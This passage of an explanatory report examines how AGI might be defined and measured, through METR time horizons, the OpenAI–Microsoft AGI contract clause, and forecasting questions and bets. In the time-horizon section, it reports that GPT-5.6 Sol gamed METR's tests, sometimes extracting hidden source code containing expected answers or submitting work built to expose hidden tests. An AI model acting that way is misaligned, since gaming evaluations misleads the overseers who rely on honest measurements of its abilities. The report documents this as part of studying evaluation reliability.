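*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *P* the model's chance of success, *H* its 50% horizon, and *β* a number that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives one half.

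Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Time a person needs | Successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 |
| 1 hour | 80 |
| 4 hours | 50 |
| 16 hours | 20 |

A curve with *H* = 4 hours and *β* = 1 fits these results almost exactly. The model's 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Real results are much more scattered.

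A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the mixed third. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks it always got right could rely on it far more than one who knew only the 50% figure.

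### The latest figures and their error ranges

The table shows values from the data file behind METR's page, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded them in October 2026. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
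| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The range for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, because only five of the 228 take people that long.

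The file has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These are exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which another company released seven months earlier, so they were probably attributed to Astra by mistake.

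METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If so, Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, more than three times the figure Huxiu reported.

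Cheating can affect the estimate even more than the shortage of long tasks does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, or submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how the testers scored these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
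|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting cheating as failure seems the best choice for a threshold, since an employer would reject the work. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

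### Why the required reliability matters so much

Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The reason is that its curve is shallow. Its success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a much higher success rate requires much shorter tasks. In the formula above, the longest task a model can do at success rate *p* is

*H* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/*β*)

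Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.59. If *β* were 3, its 80% horizon would be about seven and a half hours. The table extends the curve with *β* of about 0.59 to higher success rates, so only the first two rows are METR's estimates.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

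The last rows are calculated from the formula and may not describe Opus 4.6 accurately, since the curve may fit very short tasks badly. For similar reasons, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at a 50% success rate, but Gemini leads at 80%. The error ranges overlap so much that either lead could be due to chance.

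METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same of higher reliability levels. If so, requiring higher reliability delays reaching a threshold but doesn't prevent it. METR currently estimates that horizons double about every 129 days. At that rate, if a model's 50% horizon is six times its 80% horizon, as is typical in the table, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would make the delay about three years.

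How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone can spot one. A 50% success rate may be enough for writing code that has good automatic tests, because the user can discard the attempts that fail. The same rate would be useless for preparing tax returns if nobody could tell which ones were wrong.

A definition of AGI also needs to account for how often people fail. METR calculates the length of a task only from successful human attempts, so a time horizon doesn't show whether people would succeed more often than the model. If half of the experts gave up on a 16-hour task, a model that succeeded half the time would have matched them. A fairer test of human-level ability would require a model to match the success rate of people given the same task, rather than a rate of 50% or 80% chosen in advance.

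### What a two-hour task means

METR acknowledges most of the limits of its measure. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a ten-hour horizon in one field might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another. A horizon may not be a useful summary for work like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where length made little difference to success.

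In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) says that the mix of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, because with about 230 tasks, the result depends heavily on which kinds are common at a given length. However, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, most of the new results fell within the earlier error ranges. The larger set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but none took longer than 30 hours.

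How long a task takes people depends on how well they know the code, and the professionals METR times start with no knowledge of the project. For example, a newcomer might need two hours to fix a bug that the program's regular developer could fix in 20 minutes. If METR timed regular developers instead, the model's results wouldn't change, but its horizon could be six times shorter. METR accepts that its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An established employee would therefore need less than a day for the work represented by an eight-hour horizon.

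Leaving out failed attempts probably has the opposite effect, understating the model's horizon. The people who give up on a hard task might have needed the most time to finish it, so the average time of those who succeed is likely to be too short. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still be difficult for colleagues to use. This helps explain how Astra can have a horizon of a working week but produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and again none met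 Epoch's standard for employees.

### Automated AI research as an alternative threshold

Some people prefer a narrower threshold than AGI, the point at which an AI can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system could help build its successors, so it might change the pace of AI development before any AI could do most other jobs. AI researchers are also a clearer reference group than "humans", and AI companies can observe the work directly.

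But "the work of AI researchers" can involve very different levels of independence. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that advances the field under human supervision. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and a stricter threshold would require AI to do this too.

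*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a team that mostly needed training runs monitored would find its research closer to automated than a team that mostly wrote serving code.

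Human help is common even when AI completes a task successfully. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. A change in which AI wrote 99 lines and a person corrected one would count among the 88%, so the figure is a better measure of autonomy than of how much labour AI saves.

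Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At 80% success, the horizon he derives from METR's data is 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google did for the same models. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

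The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour figure from an index of many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it directly. In the companies' data, some of the tasks that researchers assign may be impossible even for a person, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate will be too high if they give agents only work that looks suitable, and it will understate progress if they delegate harder work as models improve. Even so, METR's own results on messy tasks would lead one to expect a large gap.

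The November update tested some of the abilities that separate a researcher from an intern. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

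Another measure of automated research is how much faster a company improves its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

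Measuring how much AI speeds up research takes in the judgement and coordination that short tasks leave out, but the result is also affected by other factors, such as more computing power or better staff. Even a large speed-up wouldn't prove that AI had replaced researchers, because AI could double the pace of research while people still made every important decision.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If people with access to private data can't be more certain than that, the public has little chance of settling the question.

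### Would a horizon of a month or a year be AGI?

If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the 3.6-month doubling continues, the best models would reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 20 months. On MirrorCode, a test described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents have already completed some software tasks that would take a person weeks. Each task is to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can compare their program's behaviour with the original's as they work, so they know when something is wrong. METR found agents much weaker where success depended on strategic judgement or on predicting an opponent.

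A horizon of a month, or even a year, on tasks like MirrorCode's would therefore not amount to AGI. A one-year horizon across a representative sample of mental work, with the reliability of the people who do that work, would be far stronger evidence. A system with that horizon and reliability would have to recover from its own mistakes, keep track of decisions it made months earlier, and detect when a plan no longer made sense.

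Collecting that evidence would be very difficult. Timing three people on each of 20 year-long tasks would take 60 years of expert labour. Self-contained tasks of that length are also rare. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. Most projects that really take a year involve colleagues, customers and changing goals, which METR removes so that it can score tasks automatically.

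Task length doesn't measure some human abilities. Reading a clock takes a person a few seconds, and a model that often gets it wrong could still have a very long time horizon in programming. That model would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI. Time horizons also mostly leave out learning on the job, because they are based only on whether the model finished the task.

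## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract: AGI as a legal trigger

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, one of its main investors, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, so the two companies needed one that would hold up in court, even while researchers disagreed about which tasks or what time horizon should count.

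### The 2019 agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its growing computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI (Fortune, 2024). According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, these terms were meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI.

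The announcement described an AGI as a system that masters a field as well as a world expert does, and masters more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, which became public in May 2026 through an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and is quoted in The Verge's note *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). It follows OpenAI's Charter almost word for word in defining AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system that did most jobs slightly better than people do would meet this definition even if it weren't a world expert in anything. A system with expert knowledge of physics, law and music that needed constant supervision might fit the announcement's description but not the contract's.

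According to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI. Reuters' 2026 commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that the concession was probably easy to make at the time.

### A threshold of $100 billion

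Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), so it had much more to lose from a vague definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI (recounted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the companies added this test to the existing requirement to outperform people.

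According to a different account in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, reposted as *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's board could declare AGI if it acted in good faith. It could also declare a higher tier, "sufficient AGI", when its systems could earn the future profits due to Microsoft. The $100 billion test closely resembles this higher tier. If the two are the same, OpenAI could have declared ordinary AGI without meeting any profit target.

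Accounts also differ on what Microsoft would have lost. The New York Times reported that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology, but The Information's source said Microsoft would keep access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, including AGI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer also described the 2023 deal in court as extending Microsoft's access to AGI.

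The size of the target came from OpenAI's structure, which capped investors' returns. Fortune (2019) reported a cap of 100 times their investment for the first backers. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, disclosed at the trial, put the company's own target at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times its money. According to a tax expert who testified for Musk, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all its investors in full, and profits beyond that were to go to its nonprofit parent.

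A profit test made commercial sense because, without one, OpenAI could have declared AGI soon after taking Microsoft's $10 billion and ended some of Microsoft's rights before Microsoft had earned much back. The test would keep those rights in place until OpenAI was able to pay. It depended on whether the software could earn enough, so Microsoft didn't need to know whether it was intelligent.

Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A program that only chose advertisements could make $20 billion a year in profit and reach $100 billion in five years, while a system that could do almost any office job might never reach that total. If three companies sold equally capable systems, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and a product with $150 billion in sales and $150 billion in costs makes no profit. Keeping the Charter's wording as a second requirement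 would exclude the advertising program, but a general system that earned too little still wouldn't qualify.

The AGI threshold may also have risen over time. Microsoft's $92 billion was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, apart from inflation, reaching about $191 billion after four years. If the threshold followed that amount, the same system might have qualified in 2025 but fallen far short in 2029.

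The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on profits already earned would have ruled out AGI for years, whatever the models could do. But the ability to earn $100 billion is harder to verify than past profits, which accountants can audit. Assessing it requires forecasts of prices, customers and competitors, so any dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI would have been about those forecasts rather than the models' intelligence.

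### Why OpenAI could not be the judge

OpenAI had a large financial reason to declare AGI. Reuters estimated that OpenAI was sending about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, and nearly all of those payments would stop after a declaration. OpenAI would then keep about $2 billion more for every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, so it would recover some of this money through its shares. Even if the whole $2 billion became profit, Microsoft's share would be $540 million, leaving it about $1.5 billion worse off. A declaration would also free OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights.

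Until that restructuring, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). The worry was reasonable, since The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would fall far short of the contract's definition because programming is only one occupation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already called a company's declaring its own AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

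Microsoft could have sued, but it would probably have struggled to win under a good-faith requirement. Such a requirement concerns whether directors honestly believe what they declare, and the contract defined AGI loosely enough for honest people to disagree. Microsoft was no better placed to judge, since it gained from every year without a declaration.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors for taking on the risk of a rare disaster. Early bonds had vague terms, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over what was covered after a hurricane in 2008. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. The closest equivalent for AGI would be a benchmark score, but a developer with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to train for the test. When drug companies buy a firm with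 an experimental treatment, they instead make part of the price depend on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, an outside body with its own procedures and no stake in the sale.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, announced in October (OpenAI, 2025), also called for an outside judge, an independent panel of experts who would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Unlike a drug regulator, this panel had no public rules. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or their definition of AGI. A panel removes the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most" work meant and how much human help was too much.

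The companies also reduced the consequences of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models that counted as AGI. A declaration would even benefit Microsoft by lifting limits on the computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they still did not reveal the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The new funding may have added a second trigger. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If so, declaring AGI would have brought in money from Amazon as well as ending payments to Microsoft.

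Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The table compares the announced terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032, including AGI |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; other cloud companies may sell OpenAI's products |
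| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so this is an inference, but it is a strong one because the main payments and licences now end on fixed dates, which neither company can bring forward by making a claim about its technology.

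The renegotiation is weak evidence that AGI is impossible to define well enough for a contract. The companies had a definition from the start but lacked a way of applying it that both could trust. The panel might have provided one, but it never ruled on a declaration, so nobody knows how readily its members would have agreed. The immediate reason for the renegotiation was commercial. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service and that Microsoft thought this might breach their contract.

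When money depended on the AGI threshold, each company had a reason to favour the reading that paid it more. The $100 billion test, whatever its exact place in the contract, replaced a question about ability with one about repayment. That is a sensible way to protect an investor, but a definition from a contract is poor evidence of what its signatories think AGI is, and better evidence of their incentives. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Two months later he signed a deal in which the term still determined when payments would end.

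Musk's lawsuit didn't produce a ruling on the question either. His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI. It cited Microsoft scientists who had called GPT-4 an early "yet still incomplete" version of an AGI system. The Information observed that AGI was in the background throughout the trial but wasn't discussed directly. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

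Executives' public remarks had no contractual effect. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the clause was still in force, yet the companies stated the following February that nothing had changed. AGI Society records Brockman saying "I do think we're there" in September 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. The end of the clause may have made such remarks less risky, but Altman had made his before then.

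### AGI in American law

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" but does not define it, so companies and courts cannot take a definition from it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count this section among the act's most notable AI provisions.

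The section names artificial general intelligence four times. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also analyse technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop defences against their use of it. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The section defines only two terms, "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", and gives no test, reference group or score for AGI.

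An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but the enacted section uses the broader name. The change makes little practical difference, because the committee has to plan for advanced systems whether or not they count as AGI. The word "approach" makes a precise boundary even less necessary.

The missing definition is therefore harmless in this defence act. No company gains or loses a right when a system qualifies as AGI, and officials who disagree about what AGI is could still prepare for the same dangers. The omission would be a serious defect in a law that required a licence for AGI or banned its release, because developers would then have the same reason to argue about the definition as OpenAI and Microsoft had. Other laws may define AGI, but a court would not find a definition in this one.

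## Forecasting questions and bets that need a definition of AGI

A forecast about AGI needs a precise definition, because the person who decides whether it came true may never have met the forecaster and may be judging years later. The American defence act could leave AGI undefined because nobody gains or loses anything under it when a system qualifies.

Many forecasts don't meet this standard. The Manifold betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to be decided by whatever "industry experts" agreed on. One trader was interested in betting but refused those terms, saying such experts are biased. Elon Musk once predicted that within a year AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin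 was easier for the post to evaluate. Taelin expected AGI by the end of 2025 and defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin does. That definition is far too narrow for AGI, but it makes it clear that the prediction failed.

Anthropic's forecast has a similar problem. In March 2025 the company predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, as Sarma and colleagues note. Its description includes a system that can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that this could describe either the weakest system that counts or a more typical one. The forecast is now due, and the same model could meet it under one reading but not the other.

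### Weakly general AI on Metaculus

Question writers on the forecasting platform Metaculus define general AI by listing specific tests. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the user Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would first pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

| Test | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
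| Turing test | Reliably pass one of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award | Disputed |
| Winograd schemas | Score 90% at using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Very probably met |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam | Very probably met |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explore all 24 rooms of this 1984 Atari game from the screen alone, with under 100 hours of play | No known pass |

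Blockchain News reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained of the four tests. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, he credited GPT-3 with passing the pronoun test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. It is less certain that a model has passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can learn what gives a model away, whereas an exam stays the same as models improve. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so Metaculus would have to decide whether some other test is equivalent. Companies also train their chatbots to admit that they are AI, so someone would have to prepare a model to pose as a person.

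The Atari game is an odd obstacle in 2026, because GPT-6 Astra may well be able to explore 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the median person, although those games are turn-based, whereas an Atari game keeps running while the model thinks. A specialised game-playing program wouldn't count, because the same system has to pass all four tests. Companies also have little to gain from running the Atari test. *Montezuma's Revenge* is so famous that current models have probably read complete guides to it, which makes it a worse test of learning than it was in 2020.

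Because the system must pass every test, the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass or document. If models passed three tests by 2025 and the fourth in 2027, the answer is 2027. Uncertainty about the individual tests makes the forecast later still. If each of the four tests has an independent 80% chance of a confirmed pass by a given year, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the median date for passing all four is later than the median for any single test.

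### General AI, and a model Ferrari

Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires one system to pass four tests. A Manifold market copies its title and criteria.

| Test | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial conversation that includes text, images and audio | No known pass |
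| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions | No known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average | Average probably met, every subject unconfirmed |
| Programming | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but few developers report it |

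MMLU has 57 subjects, and GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023. The best models now match or exceed the human baseline of about 90%. It is harder to confirm that a model scores at least 75% in every subject, and enough faulty questions in one subject could keep a very capable model below that minimum. APPS seems to have fallen out of use. A separate Metaculus question from 2022, about scores on the easiest APPS problems, closed in September 2025 but was not resolved right away.

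The robot test probably affects the date most. A forecaster might be certain that models will pass the other three tests by 2027 but give a robot even odds of building the car by 2031. The forecaster's median would then be 2031, and better language models alone wouldn't change it. DeepMind's capability levels don't require physical tasks, so by then the same system could have counted as an AGI for years.

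The question can also resolve without a demonstration, either if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it can pass all four tests, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides so by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't qualify, because it wasn't about these tests. The official date is when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, so the committee could decide in 2028 that general AI arrived in 2026.

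Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. The table shows how their medians have moved, according to Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Metaculus: 11 December 2026 | Metaculus: 1 January 2032 |
| February 2025 | Not available | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

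For general AI, the middle half of the latest forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. In December 2024, forecasters thought weakly general AI was two years away, and ten months later they still thought so, although models had improved a great deal. They may have been waiting for someone to run the remaining tests more than for models to get better.

Sarma and colleagues argue that criteria like these make forecasts too early, because a few concrete tests are easier to pass than the broad idea of AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns a similar problem, that a rigid model could pass the tests without being able to develop new abilities. With only seven traders, its 76% chance of "yes" means little, but the worry is justified, since none of the four tests requires a system to learn a job over several months. The question therefore leaves out something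 most people expect of AGI, which makes the forecast date earlier, but it also requires a robot, which many definitions don't need and which makes the date later. The median doesn't show which effect is larger.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet with a less strict rule. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they list by the end of 2027. Both consider eight successes strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics.

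A panel of judges that both sides accept will decide, and may take months to do so. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided the cost would be modest, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is acceptable, but ten completely separate systems are not. There is no verdict yet, so the table gives only the closest evidence.

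| Task | Level | Closest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | No known test on these terms |
| Answer questions about new novels, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult | No known test on these terms |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Leading models still differ greatly in how often they make things up |
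| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Astra nearly perfected ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small and turn-based |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | No known test on these terms |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Agents have rebuilt large programs in MirrorCode, where they could check their work against the original |
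| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Exceptional | No known success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | No known success |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Exceptional | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Exceptional | Very probably feasible |

The last two tasks have changed most. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. For the proof task, Marcus and Brundage now suggest testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all of them. The test would cover only proofs that rely on results already in formal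 libraries, or only a few pages away from them. For the discovery task, the judges will have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, since mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

Marcus's own assessments are lower. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he wrote that he would be surprised if Astra managed even five of the ten. On 3 September 2026, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. gleem quotes that line in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus has a stake in the result, and his count of zero is probably too low now because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

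Six of the tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so Brundage needs at least two from the exceptional group. Proof-checking and scientific discovery look the most likely. If AI still can't write prize-winning books or screenplays, he needs all eight of the other tasks, and could lose because AI-written obituaries contain invented facts.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes several of the ten tasks as closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a practical version of the "well-educated adult" definition and includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things such an adult can produce. Hardly any adult could write one, and the bet predates that definition by ten months. The difficulty of the tasks matters less for the claim that Marcus and Brundage actually make.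 Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but a system that managed only six might still match a typical person at nearly everything.

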